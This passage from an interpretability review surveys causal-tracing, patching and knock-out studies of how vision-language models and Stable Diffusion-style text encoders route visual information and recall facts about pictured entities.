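Bhutani and colleagues found that restoring the text tokens in the first layers repaired almost no answers. They also ran the experiment on the image tokens, restoring all of them at one layer and counting how many of the answers lost to blur, noise or low light returned.

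At the first layer they tested, this repaired 92% to 100% of the answers in seven models. At the last, it repaired 2% at most. They define the repair limit as the layer where restoring the image tokens recovers less than half as many answers as restoring them on entry to the language model. Restoring the text tokens shows the reverse pattern, and the two curves cross their halfway points close together:

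| Model | Layers | Text tokens repair half from layer | Image tokens repair half until layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 |

The decimals are estimates between neighboring layers. At layers between the two values in each row, the clean image tokens alone or the clean text tokens alone can repair many of the same answers, so each is sufficient but not necessary for those answers. At layer 9 of LLaVA, for example, restoring the image tokens in the corrupted run would repair many answers, but corrupting them in the clean run would leave many answers intact.

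The type of damage hardly changed the result. On MMBench, the main test, each model's repair limit moved by at most 1.4 layers across blur, noise and low light. Results in NOTICE differed much more between noise and matched photos. Bhutani and colleagues degraded the pixels in all three cases and restored every image token together, so their measure depends less on how a single component responds to unusual input, but it also gives less information about which component is responsible for the repair.

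The repair limit helps interpret the earlier results for LLaVA. Li and colleagues found that the last token's attention to the object rose sharply around layer 15. But by then, most of the information from the image may already be in the text tokens. When Bhutani and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the image from about layer 10 onwards, half the answers that depended on the image survived. The last token may therefore get much of its information from words such as "dog" instead of from the visual tokens.

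The seven LLaVA heads in NOTICE are also all in layer 16 or above, and Golovanevsky and colleagues examined their attention from tokens near the end of the prompt. Heads that connect words to objects might operate in earlier layers and at other tokens, in which case the difference between BLIP and LLaVA is smaller than it looked.

Bhutani and colleagues also measured how many visual tokens they had to restore to recover answers. Within the vision encoder, they ranked the tokens by multiplying each token's change under corruption by how sensitive the answer's log-probability was to that change. Restoring the top 12 to 23 tokens recovered half as many answers as restoring all of them. In LLaVA, this took about 15 of the 576 tokens, compared with about 127 when they chose tokens at random. They don't claim that these tokens lie on the relevant object, which fits the results of Kumar S and colleagues.

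### When the score hides a recovery

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of restoring text tokens depends on what the corrupted picture contains. They ran the model on a picture of pure noise and restored the text tokens' states at every layer to their values from a run with the original picture. For questions about spatial relations, this recovered the answer completely.

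When a second ordinary picture replaced the noise, the restored text tokens did not override it. The second picture supports its own answer, which competes with the restored states, while pure noise supports none. Tracing with noise can therefore show that a route can carry the answer even if the model doesn't rely on it when given a real picture.

The results also depended on the score used. On questions about where an object lies in an artificial picture, the restored run had an accuracy of 100%, which suggests that the text tokens carried all the necessary information, but its restoration score was near zero, which suggests that they carried almost none. The model was giving answers such as "center", which was not among the options "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", so the probability of the correct option stayed low, although it was presumably still higher than that of the other three.

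### Readable information that doesn't repair the answer

After the repair limit, the image tokens still contain information about the answer, but restoring them has almost no effect on what the model answers. Bhutani and colleagues trained probes on the average image token in five models. At the deepest layer they tested, the probes kept 79% to 89% of their clean accuracy when the picture was degraded. Restoring the image tokens at the same depth repaired at most 1.2% of the answers.

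Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, found a related gap in Qwen3-VL-4B, which can locate an object by writing the coordinates of a box around it. Juanico covered the object with a patch of the picture's average color, then restored some of the 2,560 numbers in the model's final vector as it wrote the coordinates. One ranking selected the numbers that contributed most to the coordinates in the clean run, and the other selected those that changed most when the object was covered. The score was the share of objects for which the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half.

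When Juanico restored 500 numbers using one fixed list for all pictures, the two rankings recovered 10.6% and 11.0% of the lost performance, compared with 8.8% for numbers chosen at random. A separate list for each picture, based on what the covering had disturbed, did better. But making such a list requires the clean picture, so it isn't a practical way to repair the model's performance.

The two rankings differed more in the layers where they mattered. With the picture intact, Juanico took the top half of each ranking and raised any value below −0.5 to −0.5. At layer 21, raising the numbers most disturbed by the covering lowered the score by 34 percentage points, while raising those that produce the coordinates had no effect. At layer 34, it was the coordinate numbers that mattered, and raising them lowered the score by 17 points. The numbers that produce the coordinates are therefore a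 poor guide to the rest of the computation behind them. Juanico warns that −0.5 suits the final layer but can be destructive in the middle of the network, so the size of the loss at layer 21 may be misleading.

### Recognition is not recall

The answers to almost all the questions in these experiments are visible in the picture. The model has to name the color of a cow, distinguish a puppy from a goat, confirm that a dog is present, or draw a box around a spoon. It needs general knowledge of what dogs look like and what the word "dog" means, but it doesn't need to recall a separate fact about the particular thing in the picture.

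In the task that Meng and colleagues studied, the model had to supply "Seattle" from its weights. But when a photo shows a brown cow, the input already contains the answer "brown". An MLP could strongly affect that answer without storing a fact about the cow, for example by sharpening the representation of the color, converting it into a form that matches the word, or amplifying it.

Li and colleagues describe the MLPs' role as the "storage and transfer" of visual object representations. But the restored vectors come from running the model on one particular photo, and they hold information about that photo only while the model is processing it. This is different from storage in the weights, where an association remains after training.

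Finding that middle-layer MLPs matter for recognition therefore doesn't replicate the GPT result, even if the heatmaps look alike. It isn't evidence against that result either, because the model might recall facts in the same layers when a question requires it.

Corrupting the image and asking for a fact wouldn't be enough to separate recognizing the building from recalling its city. Noise that hides the Space Needle removes both the building's identity and the city, so any state that makes the building recognizable again will also help to restore "Seattle". An experimenter could trace two questions on the same noisy photo: "Is this the Space Needle or the Eiffel Tower?" and "Which city is this building in?" Both require the model to recognize the building, but only the second requires its location. An MLP that mattered only for the second question would be a better candidate for recall.

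*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses a similar contrast for a different purpose. It shows the model a picture that contradicts what the model knows, such as a blue banana, with one prompt that calls for what the picture shows and another that calls for what is normally true. It then copies the last token's states from each run into the other. Because both runs use the same picture, the trace targets the components that determine whether the model answers "blue" or "yellow". Those components may only be choosing between answers that other parts of the model have already produced, so they are not necessarily where the model recalls that bananas are yellow.

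## Whether a pictured entity reaches the layers that recall facts about it

To answer "Where was the person in this photo born?", a model has to identify the person and then recall the birthplace. Text-only models face a similar task when a question describes someone indirectly, such as "the inventor of transistors". *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that these models identify the person in their lower layers and use the result in their upper layers, and suggested that they sometimes answer wrongly because the upper layers lack the knowledge needed for the second step.

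A model could be worse at recalling facts about a person when it is given a photo instead of a name. If it recognizes the person only halfway through the network, the early to middle MLPs that Meng and colleagues linked to recall have already run. Researchers call this the two-hop problem.

### The gap between a name and a photo

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when a photo replaces a name. Their dataset, PopVQA, pairs 15,395 celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos with photos and factual questions. They asked each model to name the subject of each photo and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked each question twice, once with the name and once with the photo, for example "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and "Who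 is the spouse of the subject of this image?"

| Model | Entities identified | Accuracy with name | Accuracy with photo | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4.3 |

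SigLIP is a vision encoder that can be used instead of CLIP. The gaps are only roughly comparable between models, because each was tested with questions about a different set of entities.

When asked for the spouse or parent of someone in a photo, the models often named the person in the photo instead. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the identity arrived too late for the models to do anything more with it.

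The gap reflects more than recall, though. A model that can name a person on request may not identify them when asked about their spouse. Photos can also contain clues to the answer, such as a French team uniform that suggests an athlete speaks French. Qwen2-VL scored higher on paintings when given the picture (44.5%) than when given the title (27.6%).

Newer models still do worse on image questions than on text questions. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports drops of about 8 to 28 percentage points, with the largest in GPT-5.2. Some of these drops may occur because the models fail to recognize the object.

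*GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of 500 questions. The model could name the entity in only 35% of cases on one set and 47% on the other, but giving it the name raised its accuracy only from 6% to 8% and from 11% to 14%. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from facts it can't recall even from text, rather than from the photo. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) instead treats recognition as the main obstacle. Adding a distinctive detail to the model's written reasoning, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter, helped it find the right entity much more than adding a general description of the picture. The two-hop problem is a different failure, in which the model can name the entity and recall the fact from its name, but gets the fact wrong from the photo.

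### When the identity leaves the visual tokens

Cohen and colleagues tested how many layers into the model it still depends on the visual tokens for the subject's identity. They ran the model on two photos and prompted it to name the subject of each. At one layer, they replaced all the visual tokens' states in the first run with those from the second. If the text tokens already held the information needed to identify the first subject, the model should still name that subject.

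LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, named the second subject when the visual tokens were swapped at or before layer 14, and began naming the first when the swap came at about layer 20. This change came at layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and at layer 24 with CLIP. These layers are upper limits on when the model identifies the subject, because the text tokens may already have encoded the first subject's name at layer 14 before the new visual tokens overrode it.

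In the experiment by Bhutani and colleagues, which asked about things visible in the picture, the same model stopped depending on its visual tokens much earlier. Restoring them after layer 10 repaired fewer than half the answers. Naming a person seems to require information from the visual tokens through more layers than describing a scene does, although the two experiments also scored the model differently.

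Cohen and colleagues then tested whether the visual tokens need that much processing. They froze the visual tokens at their state in an early layer until layer 20, while the text tokens could still attend to them. With the visual tokens frozen from the start, LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of its recognized entities when it used the SigLIP vision encoder and over 30% when it used CLIP. The vision encoder had already supplied enough information to identify these entities. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more processing and caught up with the other two models only when the freeze began at layer 13.

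Cohen and colleagues found a larger gap for entities that the model still identified after a freeze before layer 5 than for the rest. With CLIP, the gap was 18.2 points for these early entities and 15.4 for the late ones. With SigLIP, it was 18.3 and 17.0. If late identification caused the gap, it should be smaller for the early entities.

But the models were also more accurate on the early entities when given their names as text. As a share of that accuracy, the loss was smaller for early entities (about 41%, compared with 44% for the others, with CLIP, and 44% compared with 50% with SigLIP), so the comparison is inconclusive. Cohen and colleagues think the entity's identity may be present in the visual tokens early on but not reach the question's tokens in time.

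Knock-out experiments support a late transfer of image information to the text tokens, but they also suggest that early layers contribute. When Cohen and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the image in the last third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers, identification hardly suffered. Blocking the second half destroyed it, which suggests that the transfer happens around layers 15 to 20. Blocking progressively more layers, starting from the first, made identification gradually worse. With about five layers blocked, the model described a photo of Donald Trump only as a man in a suit and tie, but it could still name LeBron James with about ten blocked.

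Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used narrower knock-outs, nine layers at a time, mainly in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B. They asked about visible things, such as whether a door was wood or metal. Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability by about 60% in roughly the first four layers. Around layer 10, it lowered the probability by about 21% for four of the six question types and by less for the other two.

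The early loss came mostly from parts of the image outside the relevant objects, and the later loss came mostly from the objects themselves. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model first adds general information about the image to the question, then the relevant details.

Blocking the last token from attending to the image had almost no effect, but blocking it from attending to the question in the middle layers did have an effect. The visual information therefore reaches the answer through the question's tokens. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found the same route for video and sound in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. In the two-hop problem, this makes the question's tokens a likely place for the model to combine the entity's identity with the fact about it.

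### Giving the model the early MLP outputs it lacks

Venhoff and colleagues found no early MLP site in LLaVA using noise traces. They also tested whether supplying early MLP outputs from a text-only model would correct LLaVA's wrong answers.

Researchers selected 100 questions for each of three LLaVA models. The LLaVA model answered these questions incorrectly when shown a photo of the entity, but its text-only counterpart answered them correctly when given the entity's name. They ran the text-only model on a name such as "Perito Moreno Glacier", saved the early MLP outputs at the name's tokens, and copied them into the same layers of the LLaVA model.

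The LLaVA prompt has no tokens for the name, so they had to choose where to insert these outputs. They used gradients to estimate where an insertion would move LLaVA's prediction most towards the text-only model's answer. Inserting the outputs there corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% at random positions.

The improvement is evidence that the early MLP outputs contain something LLaVA lacks. But the text-only model's answers were correct by design, so the method used the right answer to choose the position. Venhoff and colleagues also reported the layer range that worked best, and both choices favor their method over the random baseline. The copied outputs might already contain "Argentina", in which case they would help regardless of what caused LLaVA's mistake, so the result doesn't show that late recognition was the cause.

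A second intervention, back-patching, tests the timing more directly by inserting the visual tokens' states from later layers into earlier ones in a second run, so that the early MLPs can process a more developed representation. *Hopping Too Late* found that this often corrected answers in text-only models. In the LLaVA models, it corrected only 13%, slightly less than random insertion of the text-only outputs. One possible reason is that the identity forms at the question's tokens, which back-patching left unchanged.

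A simpler way to give the early layers the name is to have the model write it down. Each generated token goes through the whole network from the first layer, so a name in the model's own answer becomes an ordinary text input. Venhoff and colleagues asked 14 models to describe the picture, identify the entity and summarize what they knew about it before answering. They gave the text-only models a similar prompt. Part of the results, as accuracy in percent:

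| Model | Name | Photo | Name, with reasoning | Photo, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Reasoning halved the gap in LLaVA-1.5-13B and closed it in Pixtral-12B, but didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) points out that a model relying on its own written description of a picture can't recall facts about anything the description leaves out.

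Venhoff and colleagues measured these gaps by comparing each vision-language model with the language model it was built from, except for models with no separate text-only version. Any knowledge lost in further training therefore adds to the gap. Cohen and colleagues instead gave the name and the photo to the same model. Venhoff and colleagues also list Llama-2-7B-chat as the basis of LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas Zhang and colleagues list Vicuna.

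### Models trained on images and text from the start

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the photo, and the largest losses were in language models with a vision encoder attached. Venhoff and colleagues classify five models as native, meaning their training included images from the beginning. Two, both versions of Gemma 3, had no gap, and the other three lost only three or four percentage points.

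The internal evidence comes from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both had the early and the late site when the entity appeared in a picture, as text-only models do when they receive a name. Venhoff and colleagues also trained probes to identify what a picture showed from the average state of the question's tokens at each layer. The probes did well at every layer of Gemma and Qwen. In the LLaVA models, their accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones. The pictures came from 50 ImageNet categories, so the probes tested recognition of kinds of things, not of particular people or buildings.

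Qwen2.5-VL attaches a vision encoder to an existing language model, so it isn't a native multimodal model, but its multimodal training covered more than four trillion tokens. Extensive multimodal training therefore seems able to produce the early site even in a model that didn't train on images from the start. We can't tell how much of Gemma's advantage comes from native training, because the models also differ in their data and design.

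Native models may also route visual information differently. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) found that models trained from scratch to generate both text and images tend to pass visual information through a single token after the image. Removing that token considerably impaired their understanding of the image. Models adapted from a language model spread the information over many visual tokens. The paper defines native models as ones that also generate images, so this result doesn't necessarily apply to Gemma.

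Venhoff and colleagues attribute LLaVA's problem to a format mismatch. They found that its visual tokens were almost perpendicular to word embeddings, with average cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.08. *LatentLens* (2026), however, argues that visual tokens are highly interpretable and that images and text align early.

These findings may be compatible. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work found visual tokens to be more like the text representations in later layers than like raw word embeddings. A visual token could then carry the entity's identity from the start, but in a form that the early MLPs can't use.

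Shanbhag and colleagues also copied visual-token states from layers 2 to 4 of the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B into layers 15 to 17, and the output barely changed. They conclude that these states hardly change across layers. But the model may have stopped using the visual tokens by layer 15, in which case almost any replacement would have had little effect.

### Early storage or late recognition?

Basu and colleagues concluded from their reworded questions that MLPs in layers 1 to 4 of LLaVA retrieve the fact at words such as "this building". Venhoff and colleagues also traced the question's tokens but found no early site among them.

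The choice of model probably doesn't explain the conflict, since both studies traced a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Differences in the questions also explain little of it. Basu and colleagues used a wider mix of questions, but they also found the early site in the set that asks for facts about named buildings and similar entities.

The results most likely differ because the two studies corrupted the input in different ways. Basu and colleagues reworded the text, which may account for the early site they found. Venhoff and colleagues damaged the visual tokens, so their trace follows information from the photo.

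The knock-outs by Zhang and colleagues give early storage some support, because the question's tokens receive important visual information in the first few layers. But most of that information comes from outside the relevant object, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B, swapping the visual tokens as late as layer 14 still changes whom the model identifies in the photo. The person's identity is therefore unlikely to be settled early enough for the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 to recall a fact about them.

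However, a model that recognizes an entity late can still recall facts about it. Venhoff and colleagues traced only questions that the models had answered correctly, and they detected no early site in the LLaVA models. Either the later layers of these models can also recall some facts, or their early layers contribute in a way that the trace didn't detect.

### When the picture contradicts what the model knows

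Even when a model has both the visual information and the stored fact, it may answer with the wrong one. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tested five models from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families on pictures of everyday objects, with questions such as "What color is a strawberry usually?" The models answered 92% to 96% of the questions correctly with ordinary pictures, but only 18% to 56% with recolored ones, such as a blue strawberry.

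The experiments used 73 to 212 pictures per model, all ones for which the model could give both the visible color and the usual one when asked. Copying the last token's residual stream between the two prompts located the choice between the colors in a span 7 to 16 layers long, starting 52% to 76% of the way through the network. Copying single attention heads then picked out 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network.

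When the question asked for the usual color, zeroing the outputs of the heads that favored the copied answer switched 68% to 96% of answers to the visible color. Zeroing them changed at most 7.5% of answers when the question asked for the visible color. The paper concludes that these heads bring in stored knowledge and that the model otherwise answers with the visible color.

Alternatively, the heads may carry the instruction about which color to name. The two prompts differ in words such as "usually" and "here", and a model that loses the information from "usually" might well name the color in the picture. The paper acknowledges that its results may partly reflect how the model handles the prompts, and repeats the experiment with a fixed prompt and two versions of the picture. In three of the five models, the heads selected this way mattered more for the visible color than for the usual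 one. In Qwen-VL 3B, removing them changed 40.6% of answers about the visible color and 1.4% of those about the usual color. The asymmetry therefore depends partly on how the experimenter selects the heads.

The effect extends beyond color. The same method found most of the same heads with 17 to 33 other unusual pictures per model, such as a snowplow clearing sand. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) had also identified heads that favor the picture in a conflict. Blocking their attention to the image didn't lower accuracy on POPE, the test of whether an object is present, so these heads don't seem necessary for ordinary vision.

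These results don't show where the model recalls the strawberry's usual color. The question names the strawberry, so the model doesn't have to identify it from the picture, and the interventions changed only the last token. Removing influential MLP outputs there usually had a weaker effect than removing the heads, which the paper interprets as MLPs amplifying knowledge after the heads have selected it. But MLPs at the word "strawberry" could have retrieved "red" much earlier.

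*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that replacing the last token's state left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged in nine models. Replacing the visual tokens had almost as much effect as replacing every token, while replacing the text tokens changed at most 2% of outputs. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* did find the last token important, but it used the same picture in both runs, so copying the visual tokens could not have changed the answer. The layer also matters, because replacing the last token's state has little effect at layers before the relevant information reaches that token.

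## Tracing the text encoder of an image generator

In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns a caption into vectors, and a denoising network uses those vectors to turn random noise into an image. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, the text encoder has almost the same design as a GPT model, so it is a natural place to look for the pattern that Meng and colleagues found.

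Samyadeep Basu, who led the LLaVA study, had adapted causal tracing to image generators a year earlier. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) traced both networks of Stable Diffusion. In the text encoder, the missing content came back only when they restored the first attention layer at the last token of the corrupted words. They concluded that the encoder's knowledge of objects, styles, colors and actions is concentrated there. But this is also the first layer where a clean version of the word can re-enter the computation, so restoring it may have brought back the word itself rather than knowledge about it.

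### From a caption to an image

During training, the denoising network learns to predict noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each image, called the latent, and mixes it with random noise ε:

z(t) = √α(t) · z(0) + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

As the step number t grows, α(t) shrinks, so z(t) goes from the original latent to almost pure noise. The network receives z(t), t and the caption's vectors c. Training reduces the squared difference between ε and the network's prediction, n(z, c, t).

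To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Stable Diffusion also uses classifier-free guidance to make the image follow the caption more closely. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the caption and once without it, and the model exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = n(z, c, t) + w [n(z, c, t) − n(z, t)]

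The number w sets the strength of the guidance. If w is 7 and one entry of the prediction is 0.50 with the caption and 0.40 without it, the guided value is 0.50 + 7 × 0.10 = 1.20. If restoring a state in the encoder then raises the value with the caption by 0.02, to 0.52, the guided value rises by 0.16, to 1.36, which is eight times the change. A small difference in the encoder's output can therefore have a large effect on the picture, especially over many steps.

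The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP, which learned to match captions with images. It has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP. Attention works from left to right, as in GPT. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, give the formula as:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax((QKᵀ + M) / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices computed from the tokens' vectors, and d is the dimension of the vectors in K. The mask M(i, j) is 0 if token j is at or before position i. If token j comes later, the mask is −∞, which makes its attention weight zero.

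The encoder passes its final vectors at every position to the denoising network, rather than predicting the next token as GPT does. These positions include an end-of-text token and the padding tokens that fill the remaining space. Because these tokens come after the caption, they can collect information from all of it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 400 captions such as "a cat and a dog" by hiding the vectors of all five words from the denoising network. Only 4% of the resulting images contained neither animal, compared with 1.5% when the network could read all the vectors.

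Information about the subject has to reach the prompt's last token to affect GPT's answer, but it can reach Stable Diffusion's picture from the subject's own position or any later position. We should therefore expect their traces to differ.

### Restoring one layer and generating a picture

For the caption "airplane in the style of van gogh", the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "van gogh", then restores the clean output of one attention or MLP layer at one token. The encoder runs only once per caption, so the vectors it produces after this restoration guide every denoising step. Each restoration requires a new image, so testing all 24 layers at a single token for 560 captions takes 13,440 images.

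Basu and colleagues built their captions from templates:

| Attribute | Captions | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 168 | 24 objects, 7 locations | "photo of a vase in a room" |
| Style | 560 | 80 objects, 7 styles | "town in the style of monet" |
| Color | 560 | 80 objects, 7 colors | "a blue car" |
| Action | 56 | 14 animals, 4 actions | "A giraffe eating" |

The list of 24 objects includes "tv" twice, so at most 161 of the object captions are distinct. The study also included captions about viewpoints and numbers of objects, but focused on the other four attributes because Stable Diffusion often gets viewpoints and numbers wrong even without corruption.

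An image has no correct next token, so they scored it by CLIPScore, the similarity between the image and the caption according to CLIP. They defined the indirect effect as:

indirect effect = | CLIPScore(restored image) − CLIPScore(corrupted image) |

For any one caption, the corrupted image is the same whichever layer is restored. They therefore dropped the second term and used the restored image's CLIPScore alone. This is fine for ranking the layers on one caption, but it makes different captions harder to compare. Suppose two restored images both score 0.27, while their corrupted versions score 0.18 and 0.26. Restoration raised the score much more in the first case, but the simplified measure is the same for both.

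The researchers used human judgments to set a CLIPScore threshold for each attribute. For ten captions per attribute, they asked people whether each restored image was faithful to its caption. They kept the layers whose images were judged faithful for all ten captions, calculated each layer's average CLIPScore, and used the lowest average as the threshold for that attribute in the full set.

The threshold makes the result look more clear-cut than it may be, because a layer just below it counts as having no effect. Only one layer in the encoder passed. If the encoder had its own threshold, that threshold was this layer's own average, and every other layer had to match it to pass.

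CLIPScore is also a rough guide to what a picture shows. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human ratings of how clearly a named object appeared in 500 generated images. The correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.83 for an object detector. The captions were similes such as "bread as hard as stone", where the named object (here, stone) shouldn't appear, so CLIPScore may do better on captions like "a blue car". But the scorer and the text encoder are both CLIP models, so a caption detail that CLIP tends to miss could be absent from the picture without lowering its score.

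### One layer for every attribute

For objects, styles, colors and actions, restoring the output of the first attention layer at the last token of the corrupted words usually produced an image that matched the caption. Restoring other layers, such as the attention layers of the fifth and sixth blocks, did not. In the denoising network, by contrast, many layers could restore the content.

Basu and colleagues describe the encoder result as a stark contrast to language models, where the middle MLPs stand out. Part of this contrast comes from the method. They restored one layer at a time, whereas Meng and colleagues needed windows of ten MLP layers. The middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL might not have passed the threshold either if they had been restored one at a time. A fairer comparison would restore windows of perhaps two or three MLPs in CLIP, since ten would cover most of the encoder.

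The tasks also differ. A prompt about where the Space Needle is requires the model to supply a missing fact, whereas the caption "a blue car" already names everything that should be in the picture. Generating the image still requires information about what a car looks like, but much of that could be in the denoising network. Captions such as "the British monarch" would be closer to the original task, because the model has to identify the person before it can draw them. The four main caption sets contain no captions like this.

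### The word, or knowledge about the word?

For a single attention head, leaving aside normalization, the first attention layer's output at position i is:

a(i) = Σ A(i, j) e(j) W_v W_o, for all j ≤ i

A(i, j) is the attention weight, e(j) is the embedding of token j and its position, and W_v and W_o are fixed matrices. No MLP has run yet. In "A photo of an apple in a room", the noise changes only the embedding of "apple", so restoring the clean output at that token gives the remaining layers a transformed copy of the word, which they can process much as they normally would.

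Restoring the clean embedding would return the original image by construction, but this would not show that the embedding stores all of the model's knowledge about apples. The first attention layer is one step later. Its input still contributes noise through the residual stream, but the clean signal will dominate if the attention output is much larger than the embedding.

We can also explain why later layers do worse without assuming that the first one stores anything special. Before attention is restored in the fifth block, the words after "apple" and the padding tokens have already attended to its noisy version in four earlier layers. The residual stream at "apple" also contains the outputs that those layers computed from the noise. Even the MLP in the first block is at a disadvantage, because restoring the attention output gives the MLP a cleaner input and so improves its output too, while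 restoring the MLP leaves the noisy attention output in place.

This would also explain why the result is the same across attributes. "Apple", "blue" and "Monet" involve different kinds of knowledge, but they all enter the encoder through the same layer.

The first attention layer may still store knowledge. W_v and W_o are learned weights that could turn the embedding of "apple" into a vector that already represents something round and red. With "van gogh", the layer also has to combine tokens, so it does more than pass on a word. Basu and colleagues have separate evidence for this from editing the layer's weights with a method called DiffQuickFix. But the trace would look much the same whether the layer supplied visual knowledge or only the word's identity.

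The freezing test that Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL would help show whether the first attention layer's effect depends on the MLPs at the same token. An experimenter would restore that layer's output at "apple" while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. If the apple did not return to the image, the attention layer had probably only supplied the input that the MLPs needed. If it did return, those MLPs would not be necessary, though MLPs at later tokens could still process the word. The study doesn't report such a test.

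### Two generators without the single state

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a larger CLIP encoder, and its first attention layer again stood out. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, confirmed the single state in versions 1.5 and 2.1 but found none in two other generators:

| Generator | Text encoder | Single causal state |
|---|---|---|
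| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | one CLIP encoder | yes |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | one larger CLIP encoder | yes |
| SD-XL | two CLIP-type encoders | no |
| DeepFloyd | T5, a language model | no |

They infer that the state arises only when a generator uses a CLIP encoder by itself. This fits the four models, but it doesn't explain why the others lack the state. In SD-XL, both encoders process the caption. If the experimenter restores a layer in one encoder while the other still receives a noisy "apple", the denoising network gets one good description and one bad one. Each encoder could therefore have the same sensitive layer as Stable Diffusion 1.5, even if restoring that layer in only one encoder doesn't restore the picture. Restoring the first attention layer in both encoders at once would test this.

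T5 raises a different problem because its attention is bidirectional. Every other token, including those before the noisy word, can attend to that word in the first layer, so restoring one position may not be enough. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues note that in T5, tokens after the subject's last token hold essential information about the subject. They use this to explain why their weight edits failed in DeepFloyd, but it could also explain the tracing result.

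Bidirectional attention doesn't necessarily remove an early site, however, since mT5's encoder is also bidirectional and has one. The missing state in DeepFloyd could therefore also be due to restoring single layers or using a threshold.

Perhaps the trace works when one restored position can supply the word to the rest of the system, and fails when too many noisy copies remain. This seems simpler than the storage reading, which implies that adding a second CLIP encoder moves or disperses the knowledge in the first.

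### Drawing what the encoder has so far

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, studied the encoder without corrupting anything. Their method takes the encoder's vectors after an intermediate layer, at every position including the padding, applies the final normalization and gives the result to the denoising network:

image(l) = Diff(norm(h(l)))

Here h(l) is the full set of vectors after layer l, and Diff is the whole denoising process. The images show what the denoising network can generate from a partly processed caption, but they were meaningless without the normalization.

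Toker and colleagues generated images from every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, using four random seeds per caption. Human annotators and GPT-4V answered questions about the images, such as whether a certain animal appeared. The main results cover captions for which the final layer produced a correct image.

In DeepFloyd, a single object usually appeared between layers 4 and 16 of 24. An object with a color took until layers 16 to 20, and two objects with different colors took until layers 20 to 24. Images from earlier layers often contained the right things in the wrong relation, such as a cake decorated with a cloud for the prompt "A cake on a cloud".

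Common animals also appeared at earlier layers than uncommon ones. For example, the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while the dik-dik, a small antelope, appeared mainly in the top layers. Pictures of famous people showed a human figure first and a recognizable face only at the end. Toker and colleagues argue from this gradual development that some knowledge is spread across the layers, contrary to the view that a model retrieves each fact at a particular place.

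Information about an animal may be present in earlier layers even if the animal appears only in images generated from later ones. The denoising network was trained only on the encoder's final output, so it might fail to use information that an intermediate layer already holds in another form. This can't fully explain the difference between animals, since the kangaroo and the dik-dik pass through the same layers. But the denoising network may need a less precise vector to draw an animal that is common in its training data. Rare names may also split into more tokens, in which case some of the later processing would assemble the name rather than retrieve facts about the animal.

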